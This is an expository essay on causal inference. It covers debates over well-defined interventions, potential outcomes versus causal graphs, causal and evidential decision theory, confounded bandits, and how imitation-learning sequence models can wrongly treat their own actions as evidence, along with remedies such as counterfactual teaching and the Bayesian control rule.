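
Hernán and Robins (2024), in the textbook *Causal Inference: What If*, illustrate the problem with a man, Zeus, who gains 20 kilograms between the ages of 35 and 40. In one universe he gains the weight by exercising less and dies of a heart attack at 49. In an otherwise identical universe he gains it by eating more and has no fatal heart attack before 50. The question of what would happen to Zeus if he gained 20 kilograms therefore has two answers. A weight-loss pill doesn't have this problem, because a person can directly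 take a pill.

Randomisation does not remove this kind of vagueness. Hernán and Robins describe two randomised trials of an operation with identical protocols and identical populations. In one, experienced surgeons operate on the high-risk patients, and almost nobody dies. In the other, the hospital allocates surgeons without regard to risk, and many high-risk patients die. Both trials are unconfounded, but their results differ because the protocol left open which surgeons should operate on which patients.

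Hernán's remedy is to specify the intervention more precisely. *Does water kill?* (Hernán, 2016) takes its title question from the London cholera epidemic of 1854, and *Versions of Treatment* (Lundberg, 2019) shows how one might refine it step by step. The question becomes whether drinking a swig of fresh water from the Broad Street pump between 31 August and 10 September, compared with drinking only from other pumps, kills people who receive no rehydration treatment if diarrhoea starts. The intervention need not be one that people could carry out, but the description should continue until "no meaningful vagueness remains." Hernán and Robins admit that nobody can be sure when that point has been reached. For example, experts agree that it makes no difference whether a jogger runs clockwise or anticlockwise round a park, but later research could prove them wrong.

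How much detail is necessary also depends on the outcome. If employers reject obese applicants after seeing their photographs, it may not matter how the applicants became obese.

Pearl replies that do(obesity = x) stands for a minimal change in which nature sets a person's body to a certain state and leaves everything else alone, not for diet or exercise. Similarly, tyre pressure can be changed only through the volume, the temperature or the amount of air, yet mechanics talk about the effect of pressure on the ride without saying which of these changed. Pearl argues that by Hernán's standard, blood pressure would have no well-defined effect on any organ.

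The dispute is partly about consistency, the principle that someone who in fact had X = x would have had the same outcome if an intervention had set X to x. Hernán and Taubman treat it as an assumption that can fail. In a structural causal model it is a theorem. If X already equals x, replacing the equation for X with the constant x leaves the inputs to every other equation unchanged, so Y comes out the same. But the theorem applies only to a model in which Y responds to X in one definite way, and Hernán doubts that the recorded variable belongs in such a model. Knaeble, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption*, take the practical view that consistency may fail and that investigators should assess how much their conclusions depend on it.

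An example with invented numbers shows how far the two sides are compatible. Suppose the risk of a fatal heart attack is 2 percent, and gaining 20 kilograms adds 3 percentage points. Apart from any effect on weight, giving up exercise adds 5 points and overeating adds 1. An experiment that made people gain the 20 kilograms by stopping their exercise would raise the risk by 8 points, and one that did so by overfeeding them would raise it by 4. Pearl's effect of weight is 3 points, which neither experiment would show. An investigator could still estimate it by adjusting for diet and exercise, if the records included people with the same diet and exercise but different weights. There would be no such people if diet and exercise completely determined weight.

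Total cholesterol is a harder case for Pearl. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines used it in 2004 as an example of an ambiguous manipulation. It is largely the sum of two components, one associated with more heart disease and the other with less. Raising the total by ten units could mean raising either component. This ambiguity lies in the variable itself, so keeping diet and exercise fixed would not remove it. Pearl accepts that an instruction such as "paint the wall red or blue" generally gives a range of outcomes instead of a single value, and says that obesity, too, should ideally be a list of many factors. So the do-operator does not require a named procedure, but it does require variables defined finely enough that the outcome depends on them in only one way.

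VanderWeele (2018) proposes a similar condition in the appendix to *On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework*. An intervention is well defined for a given outcome and population if setting X to x gives each individual a unique outcome, or a unique probability distribution over outcomes. Pearl thinks this is compatible with the do-operator, but he rejects VanderWeele's worry that a town could not be warmer unless the wind, the air pressure and the neighbouring towns were different too, since the do-operator holds all of those fixed.

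### Testing an effect that nobody can produce

Pearl (2019) argues in *On the Interpretation of do(x)* that a claim about do(x) can be tested even when nobody can set X directly, because it has consequences for things that people can set. His example uses the front-door graph. Researchers cannot put tar directly into people's lungs, but the front-door formula uses the effect of tar to predict the effect of smoking, and a trial that randomised smoking could check the prediction. If smoking also raised cancer risk by another route, the trial would find a larger effect than the formula gives, which would show that the model was wrong. Agreement would support the model without proving it, since two errors might cancel. Pearl compares the test to the discovery of Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the path of Uranus.

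Knowing the effect of a variable we cannot set directly is also useful for planning. If cholesterol had no effect on life expectancy, a new diet could not lengthen life by lowering cholesterol, even by a large amount. If trials showed that the diet lengthened life anyway, it would have to do so in some other way.

### Graphs and potential outcomes

Hernán, VanderWeele and most economists who study causes use potential outcomes, an approach that goes back to the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin. Each person has one potential outcome for each treatment option, Y₁ with treatment and Y₀ without it, and the effect on that person is Y₁ − Y₀. An investigator observes only one of the two outcomes. The investigator states assumptions about these quantities rather than drawing a graph. For example, one assumption might be that treatment is independent of Y₁ and Y₀ among people of the same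 age.

Pearl maintains that the two languages are logically equivalent, so a theorem in one is also a theorem in the other. To derive a person's potential outcomes from a structural model, one replaces the equation for X and solves the remaining equations using that person's disturbances. Conversely, any set of potential outcomes that obeys a few axioms corresponds to some structural model.

The economist Guido Imbens compared causal graphs with potential outcomes in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2020) and preferred potential outcomes for most work in economics. He grants that graphs display assumptions clearly and help when a model has many variables. But economists usually work with few variables and rely on assumptions that a graph does not show.

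One such assumption is monotonicity, which in a drug trial means that the offer of the drug makes no patient less likely to take it. Suppose patients can also buy the drug elsewhere. Of every 100 patients, the offer persuades 40 who would not otherwise have taken it and deters 10 who otherwise would have. The drug raises the chance of recovery by 10 points for the first group and by 40 points for the second, so the offer causes about 4 recoveries and prevents about 4. Use of the drug rises by 30 points and recovery does not change, so the instrumental-variable formula gives an effect of zero for a drug that helps both groups. Monotonicity rules this case out, but the causal graph does not show whether it holds.

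Imbens is comparing how useful the methods are in practice, so their equivalence does not refute him. His example does not refute Pearl either, because a structural model contains functions as well as arrows, and one can require that the function for taking the drug never decreases when the offer is made. Graphs are more useful in the check-up example, where a useless supplement looked protective. Few people could tell by reflection whether taking the supplement is independent of Y₁ and Y₀ among those who had a check-up, but the graph shows that the check-up is a collider.

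The two camps also differ about which variables can be causes. Some users of potential outcomes accept the slogan "no causation without manipulation" and would not call sex or race a cause. Pearl counts sex as a cause because height and hormone levels respond to it. He would also let an economist write earthquake damage as a function of the earthquake's intensity without first explaining how anyone could manipulate that intensity.

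### Acts and actions

When a coin toss decides who takes a drug, it removes the arrows in the causal graph that run from the treatment's usual causes to the treatment. A person's choice has causes, so it is less clear that choosing X amounts to do(x).

In *Causality* (2000), Pearl distinguishes acts from actions. An act is a choice seen from outside, as the result of someone's beliefs, character and circumstances, so it can be predicted and is evidence about those causes. An action is an option that someone is still considering. Pearl holds that an action provides no evidence while the person is deliberating, and that the person should evaluate it with do(x). For example, someone who sees a colleague running for the train can infer that the colleague is late, but deciding to walk would not make the colleague any less late.

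Causal decision theory agrees with Pearl. In his notation, it recommends the action a with the highest value of

Σ_y P(y | do(a)) U(y),

where U(y) measures how good outcome y is. Evidential decision theory, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed in the 1960s, uses P(y | a) instead. It recommends the action that the agent would be most pleased to learn of having performed.

A familiar objection to choosing actions by observed frequencies is that this seems to favour avoiding bad news over avoiding bad outcomes. Suppose 10 percent of people are seriously ill, and 90 percent of the ill but only 10 percent of the healthy go to the doctor. Half of those who go are therefore ill, compared with about 1 percent of those who stay at home. Someone who used these figures to decide whether to go would stay at home, although staying at home makes nobody healthier.

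Evidential decision theorists have an answer, often called the tickle defence, which the philosopher Ellery Eells worked out in detail. People go to the doctor because they have symptoms, and a person who is deciding whether to go already knows about the symptoms. Among people with the same symptoms, those who go are no more likely to be ill than those who stay at home. In Pearl's terms, the symptoms block the back-door path between the visit and the illness, so

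P(ill | visit, symptoms) = P(ill | do(visit), symptoms),

and the two theories give the same advice.

The defence is weaker in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the player would also take an open box containing a thousand. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, conditioning gives an expected 990,000 dollars for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both. But the money is already in place, so taking both boxes adds a thousand dollars whatever the closed box contains. If the predictor relied on a trait that players cannot detect in themselves, they have no symptom to condition on, and the theories recommend different choices. Evidential theorists point out that players who take one box usually leave richer. Causal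 theorists reply that the predictor rewarded those players for what they were like beforehand, which their choice cannot change. Philosophers have not settled the matter, though Pearl blames the puzzle on treating an action as though it were already an act.

### A casino that exploits inclinations

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, describe a case in which a player does badly by ignoring the evidence in a choice. A casino has two slot machines, M1 and M2. It has found that gamblers' choices depend on whether they are drunk and whether the machines are blinking, though the gamblers do not know this. Half of all gamblers are drunk, and the lights blink half the time, independently. Sensors detect who is drunk, and the casino sets the chance of winning accordingly:

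| Gambler | Lights | Inclined to play | Chance of winning on M1 | Chance of winning on M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | M1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober | Blinking | M2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk | Off | M2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk | Blinking | M1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

In every row, the machine that attracts the gambler is the worse one. The law requires a payout rate of at least 30 percent. A state inspector pays randomly chosen gamblers to play randomly chosen machines. M1 pays out at the average of its column, (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20)/4 = 0.30, and M2 also pays out at 0.30, so the casino passes. Gamblers who choose their own machine win only (0.10 + 0.20)/2 = 0.15 of the time on either machine.

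Neither the observed nor the randomised rates help a gambler choose, because in each case the rates are equal for the two machines. The observed rates cover only gamblers who followed their inclinations, while the randomised rates mix gamblers sent to the machine they wanted with gamblers sent to the other.

The useful quantity is the chance of winning on one machine for someone who was about to play the other. Call it q for playing M2 when inclined towards M1. Half of all gamblers are inclined towards each machine, and those inclined towards M2 win on it 15 percent of the time, so the inspector's figure for M2 must satisfy

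0.30 = 0.5 × q + 0.5 × 0.15.

This gives q = 0.45, which matches the average of 0.50 and 0.40 in the table. The same holds for M1. Gamblers who notice which machine attracts them and play the other will therefore win three times as often as those who follow their inclination.

Such gamblers treat their inclination as an act, in Pearl's sense, and so as evidence about the drink and the lights, but they treat their final choice as an action. The inclination blocks the back-door path from the choice to the payout, much as symptoms did for the visit to the doctor, so an evidential decision theorist who knows how both groups fare would also switch machines. Watching the casino floor would not supply that knowledge, because everyone there follows their inclination. It requires either the inspector's experiment combined with the floor records, or an experiment that stops gamblers just before they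 play and assigns them machines at random within each group.

Bareinboim and colleagues tested the idea in 1,000 simulations of 1,000 plays each. They used Thompson sampling, a learning method that tends to pick whichever option has done best so far while still trying the others. They measured regret, the winnings a player loses by not always choosing the better machine. The standard method did not use inclinations and had an average regret of 150, about the same as choosing by coin toss. A version that recorded the inclination as extra information had a regret of 11. Regret fell to 0.9 in a third version, which also started with the win rates of gamblers who follow their inclinations and weighted its choices towards the machine that looked better.

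In a second simulation, M1 had the higher win rate in the records (0.40 against 0.15), but M2 did slightly better under randomisation (0.375 against 0.35). The best policy was again to go against the inclination, which won 45 percent of the time. The regrets were 84, 13 and 5.

Most of the improvement came from recording the inclination, which any learning method that accepts background information could do. Bareinboim and colleagues reply that some variables are unsafe to use as background information, and that identifying the safe ones requires causal knowledge. The check-up in the supplement example supports this reply.

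The advice to switch also depends on the gambler's inclination staying the same. A gambler who switches for long enough may begin to feel drawn to the better machine from the start. If that gambler keeps going against the first impulse, the win rate will fall back to 15 percent.

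## When a learner treats its own actions as evidence

The gamblers in the casino could learn something from their own inclinations, because drink and blinking lights had influenced those inclinations. A learner can also read information into an action that carries none. This can happen when engineers train a system to predict what somebody else will do and then let it act on its predictions.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The agent whose behaviour appears in the records is the demonstrator, though many papers say "expert". A sequence model is a model trained to predict the next item of a sequence from the earlier ones, and language models are the best-known kind. Suppose a car logs what its human driver does (a) and what its sensors register afterwards (o). A sequence model trained on such logs gives a probability for the driver's next action:

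P(aₜ₊₁ | a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ).

This predictor can be used to drive without anyone specifying a goal or a reward. The system draws an action from the distribution, carries it out, adds the action and the next sensor reading to the sequence, and repeats. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a report from the AI company DeepMind, showed that this method fails in general, even if the model predicts the demonstrator perfectly. The report calls the error self-delusion, or auto-suggestive delusion. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. Human drivers who have heard the weather forecast slow down for ice that the car's sensors cannot detect. A car that imitates them without hearing the forecast may infer from its own high speed that there is no ice.

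### The prize and the frog

One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the two arrangements are equally likely. A demonstrator who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. θ is the number of the box with the prize, a is the box opened, and o is what was in it. The records contain a and o but not θ, so half the entries read "box 1, prize" and the other half "box 2, prize".

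A model that has learned this distribution predicts the demonstrator as well as possible without knowing θ. It gives each box a probability of 1/2 of being opened. Once the demonstrator has opened one, the model predicts a prize with certainty, which is correct because the demonstrator opens only the box with the prize.

Now let the model choose. Its prediction gives each box a probability of 1/2, so it picks one at random, say box 1. If it treats this choice like any other entry in the records, Bayes' rule gives

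P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1.

The learner is now certain of a prize, as it would have been after picking box 2, but half the time it will find a frog.

The random choice is an intervention. In the demonstrations an arrow runs from θ to a, since the demonstrator knew where the prize was before choosing, but θ has no influence on the learner's choice. Deleting the arrow gives

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = ½,

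and the back-door formula, with θ as the adjustment variable, gives

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

If the learner could see θ before choosing, conditioning on its action and intervening would give the same answer, because the action would provide no further information about θ. The correct answer also depends on the direction of the causal arrow. If a stagehand secretly put the prize in whichever box somebody chose, the records would look the same, but the learner would be right to feel certain that the prize was in the box it chose.

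### Five arms

Once the learner has seen the outcome, it can update its belief about θ in two ways. With ∝ meaning "is proportional to", they are

conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The factor that drops out, P(a | θ), is the demonstrator's policy. It measures how strongly an action supports each value of θ, and it belongs in the calculation only if the demonstrator chose the action. The last factor stays in both calculations because the learner can still learn from the effects of its actions.

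In the box example, the delusion ends when the lid comes off, but in a longer task every new action can reinforce it. The second example from Ortega and colleagues is a slot machine with five arms, a type of problem called a multi-armed bandit. One arm pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The demonstrator knows which arm is best and pulls it with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1. Here θ is the best arm, and each arm starts with a 0.20 probability of being the best.

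Suppose the learner pulls arm 3 and wins nothing.

| If the best arm is | Starting probability | Demonstrator pulls arm 3 | Arm 3 pays nothing | Belief after conditioning | Belief after intervening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 3 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Any one of the others | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Conditioning multiplies the three probabilities in each row, which gives 0.030 for arm 3 and 0.015 for each of the other four arms. The total is 0.090, so arm 3's probability is 0.030/0.090 = 0.33. Intervening leaves out the demonstrator's policy, so the products are 0.05 for arm 3 and 0.15 for each of the others. The total is now 0.65, and arm 3's probability is 0.05/0.65 = 0.08. The same losing pull therefore makes arm 3 look better under conditioning and worse under intervention.

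When the learner conditions on its own actions, pulling an arm multiplies the odds that it is the best arm, relative to any other, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A win then multiplies the odds by 3, and a loss divides them by 3. A losing pull therefore doubles the odds and a winning pull multiplies them by 18, so every pull raises the arm's odds, whether it wins or loses. After five losing pulls of arm 3 in a row, the learner gives arm 3 an 89 percent probability of being the best, compared with about one in a thousand if it treats its pulls as interventions.

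Ortega and colleagues printed three simulated runs of twenty pulls for each method, with arm 1 the best. With conditioning, one run settled on each of arms 1, 2 and 3. The learner that settled on arm 3 pulled it 19 times out of 20 and won five times. With intervention, all three runs tried several arms and ended mostly on arm 1, which accounted for 14 of the last 15 pulls.

These runs illustrate the tendency but are a poor guide to its size. There are few of them, and they may come from a more consistent demonstrator than the one described in the text. Even a model certain that arm 3 is best should pull it only 60 percent of the time, as that demonstrator would. But the run that settled on arm 3 ends with 18 pulls of it in a row, which would happen about once in 10,000 times at that rate.

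### When the delusion persists

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, tested the five-armed problem more thoroughly. They varied how often the demonstrator pulls a wrong arm and how often the feedback about an arm is wrong, and ran 100 trials of 2,000 pulls at each setting. The learner that intervened matched the demonstrator at every setting except those where the feedback was wrong exactly half the time and so carried no information. The learner that conditioned matched the demonstrator at some settings. At others it kept pulling whichever arm it chose first, which was the best arm in one trial out of five. A small change in either error rate could switch it from success to failure.

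A short calculation shows why the switch is so sharp. Suppose a learner that conditions is almost certain of a wrong arm. Imitating the demonstrator of the earlier example, it pulls that arm 60 percent of the time and the truly best arm 10 percent of the time. If the feedback is wrong with probability q, one pull of either arm provides average evidence of

D = (1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q)

in favour of the best arm. The learner's own pulls count as evidence of size ln 6 for whichever arm it pulled. The logarithm of the odds in favour of the wrong arm therefore changes each round by an average of

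0.6 × (ln 6 − D) − 0.1 × (ln 6 + D) = 0.5 ln 6 − 0.7D.

In the original example q is 0.25, and the odds of the wrong arm grow by 0.51 a round on this scale. If q is 0.10, they shrink by 0.33 a round. The odds switch from shrinking to growing when the feedback is wrong about one time in seven. Below that rate the learner eventually recovers from any false belief, but above it a false belief tends to grow stronger, however long the learner plays.

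These learners computed their beliefs with exact formulas. Vuorio and colleagues tested whether a neural network would learn the same error from examples. They trained a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, to predict the demonstrator in the five-armed problem, and generated fresh demonstrations throughout training to rule out a shortage of data as the cause. On new demonstrations, the network's predictions closely matched those of the exact conditioning formula. When the network chose its own arms, it still followed that formula and did much worse than the demonstrator.

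They found a similar failure in three simulated control tasks. In one, a lunar lander's left and right engine controls might be swapped, and only the demonstrator knew whether they were. A network that had to infer this performed much worse than one that was told. But the researchers had designed the tasks to provoke the problem, adding noise so that the demonstrator's actions were a clearer guide to the hidden variable than the environment's behaviour was. The results show that trained networks can mistake their own actions for evidence about a hidden variable, but not how often this happens in tasks that weren't designed to cause it.

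### Thompson sampling

A learner that treats its actions as interventions ends up using Thompson sampling, the method that the simulated casino players used. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) contrasts it with a greedy method, in which the learner acts on its average estimate of the unknown quantity. In Thompson sampling, the learner instead draws one possible value at random, according to its current beliefs, and takes the action that would be best if that value were correct.

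To see the connection, write out the probability that the imitating learner chooses action a:

P(a) = Σ_θ P(a | θ) P(θ).

The learner can draw an action from this distribution by first drawing a value of θ from its current beliefs and then doing what the demonstrator would do if that value were correct. If the demonstrator always takes the best action, this is Thompson sampling. After the losing pull of arm 3, for example, the learner would choose arm 3 with probability 0.08 and each other arm with probability 0.23.

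The learner explores here without being told to and without trying to maximise a reward. It also copies the demonstrator's mistakes. In the five-armed problem, the demonstrator pulls the best arm only 60 percent of the time, and the learner will do the same even when it is certain which arm is best.

### The argument and its premises

The case for expecting self-delusion rests on four premises:

1. The demonstrators used information that is missing from the records.
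2. A model that predicts the demonstrators infers this information from their actions.
3. The learner chooses its own action without the information.
4. The model updates on that action anyway, as though a demonstrator had chosen it.

If all four hold, the learner's beliefs shift towards whatever would have led a demonstrator to do what the learner happened to do.

Whether information is missing depends on the task. If demonstrators knew only what the records show, P(a | θ), given the past, would be the same for every θ and would cancel out of the posterior. The problem also disappears if the observations reveal θ. Ortega and colleagues accept that in many domains the observations are rich enough that self-delusion has little effect. In the five-armed problem, if the feedback were wrong only one time in a hundred, a losing pull would multiply an arm's odds by 6/99 under conditioning, and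 false beliefs would not last long. The observations must also come early enough. For example, opening a box reveals everything about the prize, but only after the learner has chosen.

Training encourages a learner to infer hidden information from a demonstrator's actions because doing so improves its predictions. This inference requires a memory of those actions, so a learner that sees only the current observation cannot delude itself in this way, but it also cannot discover which arm is best. Swamy and colleagues describe this as a dilemma for anyone who trains only on recorded demonstrations, and they found signs of it in a simulated robot that had to run at a speed known only to the demonstrator. Giving the learner the last five steps of history made it perform worse. That result fits self-delusion, though a learner can also rely too heavily on its past actions for other reasons.

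The third premise holds whenever the learner's choice depends only on the recorded past and a random number. It fails if a human takes the wheel for a few seconds, because the human may have heard the forecast. The human's slowing down is then evidence of ice, and the model should condition on it. A system that shares control with people therefore needs a record of who chose each action.

One objection to the last premise is that ordinary probability theory does not require the mistake. If a model correctly describes how the learner chose its action, then P(a | θ) is the learner's own policy. Given the past, that policy does not vary with θ, so the term cancels and conditioning gives the right answer without a do-operator. Ortega and colleagues point out that engineers who design controllers rarely make this mistake, because they treat an action as a setting they choose and leave it out of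 the probability model. The error comes from using the demonstrator's policy to explain the learner's action. But a sequence model trained only on demonstrations has learned no other policy, and its input does not distinguish its own actions from a demonstrator's. The premise is therefore plausible for such a model, unless its training has taught it to tell them apart.

### Factual and counterfactual teaching

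Ortega and colleagues propose a way of training that does this. A trainer draws a value of θ and reveals it to the demonstrator but not to the learner. Each round then has five steps:

1. The learner gives a probability for each action the demonstrator might take next.
2. The learner draws its own action from these probabilities and carries it out.
3. The demonstrator says what it would have done in the same situation, and the learner pays a penalty of −log P(ā), where P(ā) is the probability it gave to the demonstrator's answer ā.
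4. The environment responds to the learner's action, and the learner pays a similar penalty according to how badly it predicted the response.
5. The learner's action and the response go into its memory, while the demonstrator's answer does not.

The penalty on predictions of the environment is called factual teaching, because it concerns something that happened. The penalty on predictions of the demonstrator is called counterfactual teaching, because it concerns an action the demonstrator would have taken but did not.

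We can see why this works in the five-armed problem by comparing 1,000 cases in which a demonstrator pulled arm 3 first with another 1,000 in which the learner did.

| | Demonstrator pulled arm 3 | Learner pulled arm 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Arm 3 was best | 600 | 200 |
| Arm 3 was best but paid nothing | 150 | 50 |
| Arm 3 was not best and paid nothing | 300 | 600 |
| Share of losing pulls where arm 3 was best | 33% | 8% |
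| Demonstrator would choose arm 3 next, after a loss | 27% | 14% |

A model that learns from the first column learns that a demonstrator who has just lost on arm 3 will choose it again 27 percent of the time. That is correct for demonstrators. A model that learns from the second column sees arm 3 pulled by someone who did not know which arm was best, and finds that the demonstrator then recommends it only 14 percent of the time. Nobody has to give the model a causal graph or calculate an intervention, because the learner's own random choices have already cut the arrow from θ to the action. Ortega and colleagues prove the general result. If the model is flexible enough and training reaches the best solution, its predictions equal

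P(aₜ₊₁ | do(a₁), …, do(aₜ), o₁, …, oₜ).

The procedure resembles an older algorithm, DAgger, in which a demonstrator corrects the learner in situations that the learner's own actions led to. DAgger was designed to handle unfamiliar situations, which matter less as the learner's predictions improve. But when θ is hidden, even a learner that predicts recorded demonstrations perfectly needs the corrections. Swamy and colleagues equate counterfactual teaching with another earlier algorithm, FORWARD, so the 2021 report's contribution is more the causal explanation than the training method.

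Counterfactual teaching is difficult to provide. The demonstrator must be available throughout training, know θ, and be able to say what to do after mistakes it would never have made. When either party might produce any item, as in a conversation, the model also has to learn to interpret each item in two ways, as an observation and as an intervention. For three items with two possible values each, this increases the number of possible histories from 2³ = 8 to 4³ = 64.

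### Why demonstrations alone are not enough

Old recordings lack some of the information that counterfactual teaching needs. Suppose a recorded demonstrator began by pulling arm 1, and the learner, training on the recording, pulls arm 3. The recording supplies the demonstrator's answer for the first round, but it does not show what reward arm 3 would have given or what the demonstrator would have done next.

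Switching to another recording that does begin with arm 3 does not solve the problem. Arm 3 is the best arm in 60 percent of such recordings, compared with 20 percent of all cases, so the switch would bring back the bias that the training was supposed to remove. Ortega and colleagues stress that more data would not help, since the problem persists even if the recordings contain every possible sequence.

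In the two-box example, every recording ends with a prize, so the recordings are equally compatible with a world in which both boxes contain prizes. A random choice would win every time in that world, but only half the time in the original one. As with the two coin models, no training method can resolve this ambiguity without a further assumption or some experience of opening the wrong box.

In some tasks, a reasonable assumption is enough to make the correct policy learnable from demonstrations. Vuorio and colleagues proved that infinitely many, infinitely long demonstrations determine this policy if θ stays fixed during each one and the demonstrator takes every action in every situation infinitely often. The learner can then infer from a long demonstration both how the environment behaves and what the demonstrator does for that value of θ. To choose its next action, the learner weights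 the demonstrator's behavior in each demonstration by how well that demonstration's environment would explain the outcomes of the learner's own actions so far. It ignores how likely the demonstrator would have been to take those actions.

The five-armed problem meets these conditions because the demonstrator pulls every arm some of the time, so anyone can see from a recording of 1,000 pulls which arm pays best. The two-box problem does not meet them, because the demonstrator opens one box and is never wrong. Real demonstrations may well be more like the boxes than the bandit, because skilled people seldom make every possible mistake, let alone repeatedly.

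This theorem is compatible with what Swamy and colleagues proved, although they write that a learner must interact with the environment to avoid the problem. Their proof shows only that in some tasks, early mistakes permanently harm a learner trained only on recordings. They also proved that learners that train on the consequences of their own actions can eventually match the demonstrator's average performance, provided that the history comes to reveal θ and early mistakes are not permanent.

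A learner can get some of the information missing from the recordings by practicing without a demonstrator. In the method that Vuorio and colleagues tested, the learner first explores the environment by itself. Its exploratory actions do not depend on θ, so a model trained on them learns to infer θ from outcomes alone. The researchers used this model to estimate θ for each recorded demonstration, then trained the learner to do what the demonstrator did for that estimate. In the five-armed problem, the learner came close to the exact intervention formula. In the control tasks, it matched DAgger in two out of three and came close in the third, without asking the demonstrator anything. This method requires letting an untrained system experiment, which is easier in a simulated lunar lander than on an icy road.

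### The Bayesian control rule

The idea is more than a decade older than its application to large sequence models. In *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, Ortega and Braun (2008) asked how to combine a set of controllers, each designed for a different environment, into one that works when nobody knows which environment it will face. Because the combined controller's own actions provide no evidence about the environment, they rejected the obvious method of weighting each controller by its probability given everything that has happened, including those actions.

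They explain this with a statistician who is modelling a series of numbers. She observes x₁, then her model simulates a value, x₂. She would never treat x₂ as new data about the source. Now suppose the source waits for x₂ and produces x₃ in response. She now needs x₂ to interpret x₃. Her calculation should include the probability of x₃ given x₂ but leave out the probability of x₂ itself, which is what intervening on x₂ means.

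Applying this to actions gives the Bayesian control rule. The controller updates its weights only on observations, treats its past actions as interventions, and draws its next action from the weighted mixture of controllers. Ortega and Braun derived the rule by minimising the relative entropy between the combined controller and the one designed for the true environment. Relative entropy measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference* (2013), they later argued that Thompson sampling is therefore a principled method, not just a useful heuristic.

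The rule converges on the right controller under two conditions. The evidence against a wrong hypothesis must not fluctuate too much, and any two environments that look the same while the right controller is running must require the same actions. In a simulated bandit problem with ten arms, the rule eventually did as well as Gittins indices, a method that plans its exploration in advance, although it collected less reward at first. The indices took several hours to compute, while the rule needed no preparation.

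A learner that treats its actions correctly can still be inefficient. Ortega and Braun describe two environments, one that gives a reward after k consecutive presses of button A and another that does so for button B. An optimal planner would press the same button k times and know which environment it was in. A learner using the control rule starts with equal weights on the two environments and learns nothing until a reward arrives, so it presses at random and needs about 2ᵏ presses. For k = 20, that is roughly a million presses instead of twenty.

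### A learner that imitates itself

The demonstrator can also be an earlier version of the learner. Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues studied agents that plan with a model of their own past experience in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Such a model may save computation by predicting rewards from actions alone, without predicting everything the agent will see along the way.

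In one example, an agent can visit a forest, where it meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. The reward is 1 for hugging the teddy, −0.5 for hugging the grizzly, and 0 for running away. An agent that decided in advance to hug whatever it met would earn 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on average. But an experienced agent has mostly hugged teddies and run from grizzlies. If it hugged 90 percent of the teddies and 10 percent of the grizzlies, nine in ten of its hugs went to teddies, and its average recorded reward for a hug is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.85. A planning model that omits the type of bear will learn 0.85 as the average reward for a hug.

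The mistake matters if the agent can also stay at home and earn 0.6. Its best policy in the forest, hugging teddies and running from grizzlies, earns 0.5 on average, so it should stay at home. But if its model predicts 0.85 for a hug, it will go to the forest instead.

The model leaves out what the agent saw when it acted, which is a common cause of its action and its reward. Rezende and colleagues point out that the designers control how the agent makes decisions in this setting, so they can record a variable that blocks the back-door path. One choice is the action the agent intended before random exploration sometimes replaced it with another. This is like recording which machine a gambler felt drawn to before assigning one at random. If the agent always intends to hug teddies and run from grizzlies, the model learns that a hug earns 1 when the agent intended it and −0.5 when it did not.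 Averaging over the two intentions gives the correct expected reward of 0.25 for hugging regardless of intention, while following the intention gives 0.5.

In the experiments, agents that planned with the uncorrected model and a standard search method kept going to the forest, while agents with the corrected model learned to stay at home. The correction also raised scores in a small version of Pac-Man. In a three-dimensional maze, where food appeared at random on the left or the right, the corrected model correctly predicted food at the end of a fixed route about half the time. The uncorrected model predicted it too often, because the agent in its training data had usually seen where the food was before turning.

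## Other errors in learning from recorded behaviour

A system can predict recorded behaviour well and still act badly for reasons other than self-delusion. It may lack information the demonstrator had, copy a side effect of the demonstrator's actions, end up in situations the demonstrator never faced, or treat a lucky result as evidence of a good decision. These errors can look like self-delusion from the outside, but they need different remedies.

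### A demonstrator who sees more

Drones that film a motorway from above can record the speed and position of every car, but not the tail lights, which drivers see and respond to. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, which first appeared in 2020, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) asked when a system trained on such recordings can do as well as the drivers.

In their simplest model, the traffic Z, the tail light L of the car in front and the driver's action X each take the value 0 or 1. L equals Z half the time, at random. The right action is 1 if L and Z are equal and 0 if they differ. The driver sees both and always chooses correctly. The recordings contain only Z and X, so the driver's actions look like coin tosses. An imitator that reproduces this pattern perfectly is right half the time. No policy based on Z alone would do better, so the imitator's errors come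 from missing information, not faulty inference.

Zhang and colleagues worked out a test for whether imitation can succeed. Let Y be the outcome that matters, which the recordings may leave out. The demonstrator's performance is imitable if the recordings determine a policy that gives Y the same distribution as the demonstrator's actions did, in every model that fits the causal graph. They proved that this is possible exactly when some set of variables meets two conditions:

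1. The imitator can observe all of them before it acts.
2. Together they block every back-door path between X and Y.

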